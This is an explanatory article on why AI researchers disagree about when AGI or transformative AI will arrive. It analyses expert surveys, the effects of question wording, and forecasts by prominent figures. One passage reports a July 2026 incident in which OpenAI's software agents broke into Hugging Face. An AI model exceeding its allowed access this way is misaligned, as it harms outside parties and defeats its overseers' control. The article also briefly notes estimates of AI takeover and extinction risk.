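# Why AI researchers disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and how much their expertise tells us

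## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long disagreed about when machines will match humans at intellectual work, and equally eminent researchers now give answers decades apart. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are an example. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind today's AI (Forlini, 2026). In January 2026, LeCun told an audience in Davos that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach (Kahn, 2026). That November, Hinton estimated on American television that AI could become more intelligent than people within three to ten years, according to the Hindi daily Amar Ujala (2026).

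Both men helped invent the technology, so ignorance of it cannot explain this gap. But their statements do not quite contradict each other. Hinton gave a range of years for machines smarter than people, whatever the method, while LeCun ruled out one method and, in the remarks Kahn quotes, named no year. In much of the public dispute, the two sides are likewise answering slightly different questions about slightly different levels of AI.

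### The levels of AI

Four terms cover most of the forecasts:

- Transformative AI: AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost.
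- Full automation of labour: the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

The terms HLMI and full automation of labour come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and the definitions here follow *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Grace and colleagues told respondents to leave out work for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could perform surgery better and more cheaply than a surgeon would therefore count even if no hospital bought it.

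As defined, the two terms describe nearly the same event, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Yet respondents expect full automation many decades later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but one of their guesses is that some people considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. A similar misreading appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people revised. It describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which the survey question expressly excludes.

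Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while AGI, HLMI and full automation are defined by what machines can do. The writer Holden Karnofsky proposed the term in 2016 for AI whose effects equal or exceed those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and forecasters often define it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A very capable system that nobody deploys would not be transformative, but a system with large gaps in its abilities might be if it were good enough at the work that matters most to the economy.

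AGI is the most widely used term and has the least settled meaning. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, by which he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects AGI within a couple of years, by which he means a system with uneven abilities that can still do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports Huang's and Brockman's claims. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. His AGI would have every cognitive capability humans have, and could produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, invent a new genre of art, and control a body as elite athletes do. Marcus quotes that definition at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir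 Demis Hassabis*.

The meaning people give to "AGI" also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says he would probably have called today's systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). He does not call them that now because they still cannot learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. LeCun objects to the whole idea of general intelligence. He called it "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence only appears general, and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect", The Decoder reported.

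Differences in definition do not explain the whole dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, says he shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, but he rules out AGI this decade, while Hassabis said in 2026 that it might come in 2030, "plus or minus a year". Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about dates.

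### A timeline is a set of probabilities

In this field a "timeline" is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each year, including some probability that the event comes very late or never, though newspapers usually print a single year. Grace and colleagues collected forecasts in roughly this form. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve through the three points.

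The single year that people quote is most often the median date, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two invented researchers show how much it leaves out. Ana's median date for AGI is 2029 and Ben's is 2040. Suppose that these are the chances they give to AGI existing by the end of each year:

| By the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 6% |
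| 2029 | 50% | 16% |
| 2030 | 58% | 20% |
| 2035 | 78% | 37% |
| 2040 | 86% | 50% |
| 2050 | 92% | 68% |

Ana and Ben disagree about when AGI will arrive, but neither regards the other's date as absurd. A headline would give Ana's date as 2029 and Ben's as 2040. Ben, the more cautious of the two, still gives AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and few people would ignore that chance of something so large. Ana's probability is nearly three times his, but she thinks it more than 40% likely that AGI won't have arrived by then.

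Ben assigns about five percentage points of probability to each of the next few years, more than to any later year, and less than three points to each year in the late 2030s. His single most likely year is therefore before 2030, even though his median is 2040.

Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Ana gave that outcome a 42% chance and Ben gave it 80%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favor Ben by about two to one. This is evidence against Ana's forecast, but it falls far short of refuting it. Half of her remaining 42% falls before about 2036, so her median moves to that year. It is now seven years later than before, although she has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet. A forecaster whose date keeps moving later may be foolish, or may just have given significant probability to much later years from the start.

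Public statements rarely contain enough to fill in such a table. Hinton's range of three to ten years has no probability attached. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade". That fixes one point on the curve, but its date is unclear because the phrase could mean within ten years or by 2030.

### The two camps and the people between them

Median dates for AGI or transformative AI roughly separate the two camps. Researchers in the short-timeline camp have a median date of about 2030 or earlier. They include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said at Davos that AI models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. The long-timeline camp includes researchers whose median date falls after about 2035 and those who think current methods cannot produce such AI at all. LeCun is in the long-timeline camp because he thinks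 current methods cannot do it, whatever year he might name.

Many people fall between the two sides. At Davos Hassabis also put AGI five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036, and said the systems of the day were "nowhere near" it. By late spring he was saying 2030, plus or minus a year, which moved him to the edge of the short-timeline camp. Marcus mocked him for the change and said he fully agreed with Hassabis's earlier view. Taken literally, that puts the forecast of Marcus, one of the technology's best-known sceptics, within a few years of that of the head of a laboratory building it, though Marcus may have been endorsing Hassabis's reasoning more than his dates.

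Lists that sort people into two camps leave out this middle ground. Mint's *Future of AI* sets the researchers LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng against Hinton, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who it says believe that AGI is a couple of years away. Hinton fits badly because three to ten years from November 2026 runs from late 2029 to 2036, and he could belong to either camp or neither, depending on where his median falls in that span. Mint also sorts people partly by whether they fear mass unemployment, which is a separate question from when AGI will exist.

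### Four questions under one heading

Arguments about "when AI will arrive" usually mix together four questions, and a person can combine the answers in almost any way.

One question is when a capability will exist. Sarma and colleagues define this as the first time any system has the capability, probably inside the company that built the system. Outsiders might not learn of it at once, and even the company might struggle to confirm it, because tests of narrow tasks are weak evidence of broad ability in real work.

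Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI, but the answer would not settle when it will arrive. LeCun argues that LLMs lack a "world model", an internal means of predicting what will follow from an action, and that training on text will not supply one. Hassabis also thought in January that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and named learning from a few examples, continuous learning and long-term memory among the gaps. He still gave it an even chance of arriving within the decade. If LLMs fail, AGI is far off only if the missing ideas are also slow to come. LeCun seems to expect progress on them, since he has founded a company to develop them and calls world models "the next AI revolution".

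A capability then has to spread through the economy. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after the first adoption, according to the economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite. AI may well spread faster, since companies can deliver software worldwide over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But some delay is likely, and it makes many disagreements less severe than they look. Computer scientists tend to forecast the capability and economists its effects. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

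The remaining question is how dangerous the technology is. Hinton endorses an estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade, while LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all". LeCun's stated reasons have little to do with dates, although the contrast between the two men seems to fit the common assumption that people worry more about AI the nearer they think it is. Asked about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments and called such failures preventable, an argument that doesn't depend on whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2060.

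The survey by Grace and colleagues also suggests that people with short timelines are not the only ones worried. Its respondents' combined median date for HLMI was 2047, which is a long timeline, but between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These figures describe the group and do not match each person's date with that person's level of concern, so they cannot show how closely the two are related. A long timeline does not imply low concern, because a danger thirty years away can be as grave as one three years away, and the extra time helps only if people use it. The date of transformative AI depends on capability, method and spread, and a forecast of that date does not measure the danger.

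### How the dates have moved

Predictions of human-level AI have been going wrong since the field began. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 were confident of rapid success. Advances then alternated with "AI winters", periods when progress stalled and money ran short, until it became a running joke that AGI was always twenty years away, as ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) recalls. Since 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the predicted dates have come closer. The combined median in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by a single year in the previous six. The passing of time can't explain this shift because, as with Ana, each year without AGI pushes a median later. Forecasters must have treated the new systems, or one another's opinions, as evidence. Other people's opinions partly influenced Hinton, by his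 own account, which 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026) gives in Chinese translation. He used to think that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was 10 or 20 years away, but then he talked to people inside the large technology companies, who feared that it might come within the next few years.

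## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

The 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. Each round goes to researchers who recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most of them are unknown outside their specialty, so the survey is the best evidence of what ordinary AI researchers think, rather than the few whom journalists interview. The last two columns give the respondents' combined median dates.

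| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and AI Impacts lists the number of respondents in each round. The other 2024 figures come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026, so even the newest ESPAI dates reflect opinions nearly two years old. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and dropped 472 from people it had invited by mistake.

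Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey, a year earlier than the table. That figure comes from the first report on the survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which put HLMI 37 years away. The later peer-reviewed paper gives 2060, which the table uses, but one passage in it also puts HLMI 37 years away. Both dates therefore reflect the same result, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

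The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Most of the fall came after 2022, and the dates for full automation moved later before they moved earlier. Expectations for specific skills changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a hit song, and the expected dates moved one year earlier on average. Some difference was inevitable, because a task expected in eight years cannot move 13 years closer, as HLMI did. But 11 of the 32 tasks moved later, and so did 15 of the 18 tasks that the survey had included since 2016. If respondents had based their HLMI dates on the skills that machines still lack, the two sets of dates should have moved together. They may instead have been reporting a general impression of how fast the field was moving, which changed sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release.

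### How thousands of answers become one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers, choosing the closest match from a standard family called the gamma distributions. Each curve gives a probability for every year, including years the survey did not mention. The researchers then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and the average reaches 50% in 2047. This method could produce that date even if no respondent gave it as an answer or thought it sensible.

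For example, Ana and Ben, the invented researchers with median dates of 2029 and 2040, give AGI an average probability of 39% by 2030 and 57.5% by 2035. Their joint date, when that average passes 50%, is about 2033. A third invented researcher, Carla, doubts that AGI will ever exist and gives it 2% by 2040 and 3% by 2050. Including this one sceptic makes the average 46% by 2040 and 54% by 2050, which moves the joint date back 12 years to about 2045, a date that none of the three gave.

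Averaging the years themselves would be worse, because answers can run thousands of years into the future but can't fall much before the present. Some respondents answer "never", which AI Impacts entered as 100 million years for the 2023 round. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, although the median was 70. The problem was milder in 2012 and 2013, when the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups about a less demanding version of HLMI, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081, according to the online edition of *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

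Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. One person gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. He judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. But the combined result hardly changed when he used curves that passed through every point.

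The method of pooling matters more. Adamczewski used the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the example above, that would mean using Ben's probability, however extreme Carla's is. For the ESPAI data, this reduced the influence of small groups with extreme views at either end, which narrowed the forecast by making very early and very late arrival less likely. He has very little confidence that his method is better than the original. An average lets a minority that expects AGI very soon, or never, affect the result, so the choice of method depends on whether one thinks that minority knows something the others don't.

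A reader also learns more from several points on the curve than from its midpoint. In 2023 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 20% by 2031, 50% by the familiar date of 2047, and 80% only by 2110. The 20% and 80% dates are almost 80 years apart. Adamczewski recommends that anyone who cites the survey give at least two points on the curve and avoid the single year altogether.

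### Disagreement between people and between wordings

Researchers disagree more than the pooled curve shows. Adamczewski lists the raw answers from 2023 respondents who were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 20 years. About 15% said seven years or fewer (2030 at the latest), and about 15% said 50 years or more. Short and long timelines therefore both had plenty of support among ordinary researchers in 2023, but neither represented the view of the field as a whole.

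The charts in the published paper can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow shaded band around the curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could easily take it for the range of expert opinion. With thousands of respondents, an average is precise even when they disagree completely. Grace and colleagues warn that the band narrowed in 2023 because the sample had grown, not because people had come to agree. When Adamczewski drew a band that contained 95% of the individual curves, it covered almost the entire chart.

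Part of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of each question about dates. In the fixed-probability version, they gave the number of years until the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-year version, they gave the probability that it would happen within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast in either version.

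The two versions of the question produced different answers. People given the fixed-probability version, which asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, typically said in 20 years. People given the fixed-year version, which asked for the chance of HLMI within a set number of years, typically said 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. After fitting and pooling, the 50% date is 2040 in the fixed-probability version and 2057 in the fixed-year version, or 17 and 34 years from 2023. Because people were assigned a version at random, differences between the two groups cannot plausibly explain so large a gap.

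The same thing happened with particular jobs. For retail sales, the typical answer in the fixed-year version was a 50% chance of automation by 2043. In the fixed-probability version, about 85% of respondents expected it sooner than that. Respondents probably took hints from the questions. Asking for the year in which the chance reaches 90% suggests that the event will happen eventually, while a list of periods that begins with the next ten years invites low numbers. Neither version is a better guide to what researchers really believe, and many of them probably had no date in mind before they took the survey.

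Other signs point to hasty answers. Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates in 2023, 206 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the dates got later. A machine can't be 40% likely to exist by 2033 but only 30% likely by 2043, for example. AI Impacts discarded those answers.

The surveys are good evidence that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, but much weaker evidence of when they expect it. Changing the wording of the question moves the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the 13 years it moved between 2022 and 2023, so no particular year is very reliable. But AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in both rounds, so bias from the wording cannot explain the change between them. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave a shorter wait than the combined forecast of 2022.

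### Every task by 2042, every job by 2098

The largest effect of wording is the gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour, which was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The two terms describe nearly the same event, so a gap of half a century means that respondents think the questions are about different things, or that at least one set of answers is badly wrong.

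Besides the possibility that some respondents thought about adoption, Grace and colleagues point to differences in how the survey introduced the two questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to forecast when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. They therefore reached the main question with a specific, difficult job in mind, while those who answered the HLMI question had only the abstract phrase "every task".

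Either answer could be the better one. Thinking about surgeons and other hard cases may correct an error, since people who consider "every task" in the abstract may forget how much the phrase includes, or it may create an error by fixing attention on the hardest example. A third estimate from the same survey supports the earlier date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area has covered 40% of the distance in ten years, it needs another 15 years at the same pace. The median result of this calculation was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that people gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation.

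The calculation assumes a constant pace of progress, but 60% of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it. Accounting for this would shorten the estimated wait. The calculation also covers only single areas, while HLMI requires success in all of them, including the slowest, which would lengthen the wait. The survey doesn't show which of the two dates is more accurate.

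Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and gives them equal weight. The combined 2023 forecast gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Individual forecasts are just as divided in this version, with a quarter putting the chance for 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%. The usual figure of 2047 is 26 years earlier than the combined date of 2073 because it leaves out half of the evidence. The later date has no special authority either, since it depends on weighting the questions equally, and an average of two conflicting answers is not necessarily closer to the truth than the better of them.

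People usually quote only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI; six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but the habit began with the survey's organisers. In her first report on the 2022 round, Grace gave only the HLMI forecast, and admitted in the same sentence that leaving out full automation biased the result.

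### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The group is more varied than the ESPAI samples. Changes between surveys are also easier to interpret, because they are less likely to come from a change in who answered.

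For the eighth survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Institute's definition of AGI required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. HLMI is stricter in one respect because it includes physical work. A machine that could do every analyst's job but not a plumber's might count as AGI for LEAP but not as HLMI. Dates from the two surveys are therefore not directly comparable.

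The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI, by this definition, arriving before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was slightly earlier, at 2047.

The published median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the experts give an 80% chance. The chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. If the experts spread the rest of their probability evenly over the second half of the century, that happens in about 2062, and if they put more of it in the earlier decades, it happens sooner. The calculation is approximate, since it multiplies two medians that may belong to different people,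 but it shows that the experts' true median date is later than the published one, perhaps by a decade.

The question is also about when most of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. They may take a long time to agree because the term has so many meanings, and an expert who expects that delay should give a later date than she expects for the technology itself.

An earlier LEAP question of this kind caused confusion. When the Institute launched the panel, it announced in *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that the rapid scenario best described what had happened. A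 reader objected that the announcement had probably misreported the result.

An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23%. A colleague who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that nobody could deny it would give the same answer. We therefore can't tell from the average of such answers how likely the panel thinks rapid progress is. The 2026 AGI question is better in this respect because its answers are real probabilities, though they are probabilities of agreement.

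LEAP's experts disagree with one another about as much as ESPAI's do. In 2025 the Institute asked how likely AI was by 2040 to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues. Mathematicians can check whether a problem has been solved, so vague definitions explain much less of the disagreement here than they do for AGI.

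### Do researchers think current methods are enough?

Sceptics often cite a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. The survey did not ask for dates, but 76% of its 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches (building larger systems with more data and computing power) was unlikely to produce AGI.

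The result shows that many researchers doubted the simplest argument for short timelines, but not that 76% of them had long timelines. A respondent could have thought, roughly as Hassabis does, that scaling alone would fail but that the missing ideas would arrive within five years. The term "current approaches" is also ambiguous because methods change every year. Companies now train models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers, and some respondents may have considered this a current approach while others considered it a new one.

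It is hard to tell whether the AAAI result still holds. The nearest later evidence is a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. In it 52.4% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient and 26.2% thought they might be, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary was 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

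The fall from 76% to 52% does not establish that opinion changed, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten points even if it is perfectly random. The poll is more useful for showing how loosely respondents' opinions about methods are related to their opinions about dates. About two thirds said that AGI already existed or would exist within five years. Since more than half said it needed a breakthrough, at least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers.

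### Who answers, and who asks

In 2023, 85% of the researchers with working email addresses did not take part in ESPAI, and in 2024 about 90% did not. Low response rates are normal for large surveys of busy specialists, but they can still make the results misleading if the people who reply have unusual opinions. Someone who believes that AGI is near has more reason to answer a questionnaire about it than someone who finds the subject silly.

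Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague so that people could not easily decide whether to respond based on the topic. They also tested a $50 payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate substantially, and offered it to everyone. Payment helps because it attracts people who have no interest in the subject. When they compared those who replied with those who did not, they found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This comparison can show whether a group is underrepresented, but not whether the researchers who replied hold different opinions from those of the same age, country and specialty who did not.

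Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. But it also means that the rest were forecasting something they had not considered in depth, which may be why the wording of the questions affected their answers so much. The respondents do know about AI, but mostly about their own specialties.

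The expansion from two conferences in 2022 to six in 2023 does not seem to explain much of the shift to earlier dates, since the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. Region had a clearer effect. In each of the first three rounds, people with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. Müller and Bostrom's survey suggests that the choice of community also matters. People who had attended conferences on AGI, and so had probably already decided that the idea was worth taking seriously, gave a median date of 2040, while a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050.

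Critics have also asked whether the organisers have an interest in the results. Katja Grace's AI Impacts received funding for the surveys from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund work on the dangers of advanced AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey more for its figures on human extinction than for its dates. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. The medians for the questions about dates varied widely with the wording.

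An organiser can influence a survey through the questions it asks and the results it emphasises, even if it handles every answer honestly. But AI Impacts registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised data, which allowed Adamczewski to show that the headline result depends on choices other people might make differently. AI Impacts also published a date of 2116 for full automation beside the date of 2047 for HLMI, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted only to alarm the public.

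A more serious gap concerns the companies that build the most advanced systems. ESPAI finds its respondents through published papers, and these companies now publish less of their work. As a result, their employees are probably under-represented, the 2024 survey team says, according to Portfolio. This probably makes the forecast dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the laboratory staff were. The sample is small, and explosive growth is a different question from the date of HLMI, but people who expect AI to speed up its own development will usually expect HLMI sooner.

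The results may also be biased in the other direction. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People rarely devote a career to a technology they expect to fail. Economists, or engineers who have to make new machines work in factories, might give later dates, but ESPAI does not include them.

Adding the missing laboratory staff would not change the ESPAI date much. Suppose that they make up a tenth of the field, that none of them answered in 2024, and that they would give HLMI an 80% chance by 2042, while the other respondents gave it 50%. Including them would raise the average for 2042 to 53%. If the curve rose at the same rate as in the 2023 survey, those three points would bring the date forward by less than two years. The average gives a laboratory's chief scientist the same weight as a doctoral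 student with one conference paper, so the laboratories' views can change the result substantially only if they are given extra weight.

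## What do the best-known researchers predict?

A survey counts every answer equally, but most people hear about AI timelines through interviews with a few famous researchers and executives. By late 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were naming dates before 2030, while most of the best-known critics of LLMs gave no date, and hardly anyone on either side gave a probability.

### The heads of the laboratories

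Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his forecast twice within about a year. In December 2025 he told the news site Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030. He has since told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that it could come in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He was between the two camps in January and now belongs in the short-timeline camp.

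Hassabis's list of what AI still lacks has changed much less than his predicted date. In April 2026 he named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning, and the first two were already on his list in January. He apparently now expects the gaps to close sooner, partly because of progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. But he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the shift is a change in forecast rather than emphasis.

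Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, has predicted AGI even earlier, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, whose author works on AI safety, points out that it is unclear how likely Anthropic thinks this is. Some statements from Anthropic and Amodei, such as "we expect", suggest a chance of more than 50%, but not all of them do. The author expects the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but also expects AI to be roughly doubling the speed of research engineering inside the laboratories by then. At Davos, Amodei forecast "Nobel-level" research by January 2028 at the latest, which is compatible with the early 2027 prediction.

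Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a target for his company to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie. A target is different from a forecast, because an executive may set one that he thinks his staff will probably miss. An automated researcher also need not be AGI, since AI research is only one occupation.

Summaries of these men's predictions tend to lose such differences. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Eight months later, Hassabis told Axios it was five to ten years away. He may have become more cautious, or he may have given a range all along and other people remembered the near end.

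### Researchers outside the laboratories

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from people outside the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts every few months. In November 2026 he and five co-authors predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

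Eli Lifland, the lead author, previously gave a median of about 2030 for the superhuman researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes him moving it to 2027. Thezvi's own estimate for 2027 is a little below 50%, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training technique that made ChatGPT possible, also voiced more alarm in public that month. In a series of lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that AI capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He did not give a median date for AGI with this forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he also sees a "reasonable chance"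 of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. The magazine calls such a near date for the overthrow of a government an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think extreme risks are more likely a few years away. A warning like this does not imply a near median, because someone who gave the disaster a one-in-ten chance would have good reason to sound alarmed but would still think it unlikely.

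Geoffrey Hinton's range of three to ten years, also from November 2026, begins about where Hassabis's ends.

The critics' timelines are harder to identify because they usually argue about methods. Yann LeCun, for example, dismissed LLMs in Davos but gave no year for the alternative he is building. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, recalls that François Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on LLMs had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet created ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. His complaint is about lost time and doesn't imply that AGI is still far away. Someone could believe that AGI would have arrived in 2025 without the setback and will now arrive in 2032.

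Gary Marcus rules out AGI this decade. Hassabis's new dates both fall within the decade, so the two now disagree, though their predictions were close earlier in 2026. But Marcus isn't necessarily predicting a long timeline, since AGI in 2032 would be consistent with everything he has said here.

According to Voss, Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. Kokotajlo expects the fastest progress in history in 2027.

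| Person | Date of statement | Level of AI | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields | Within two years | Remarks in Davos |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Reported in early 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target | TechCentral.ie |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2026, after May | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Magazine interview, in Tom's Guide |
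| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median in 2027 | thezvi |
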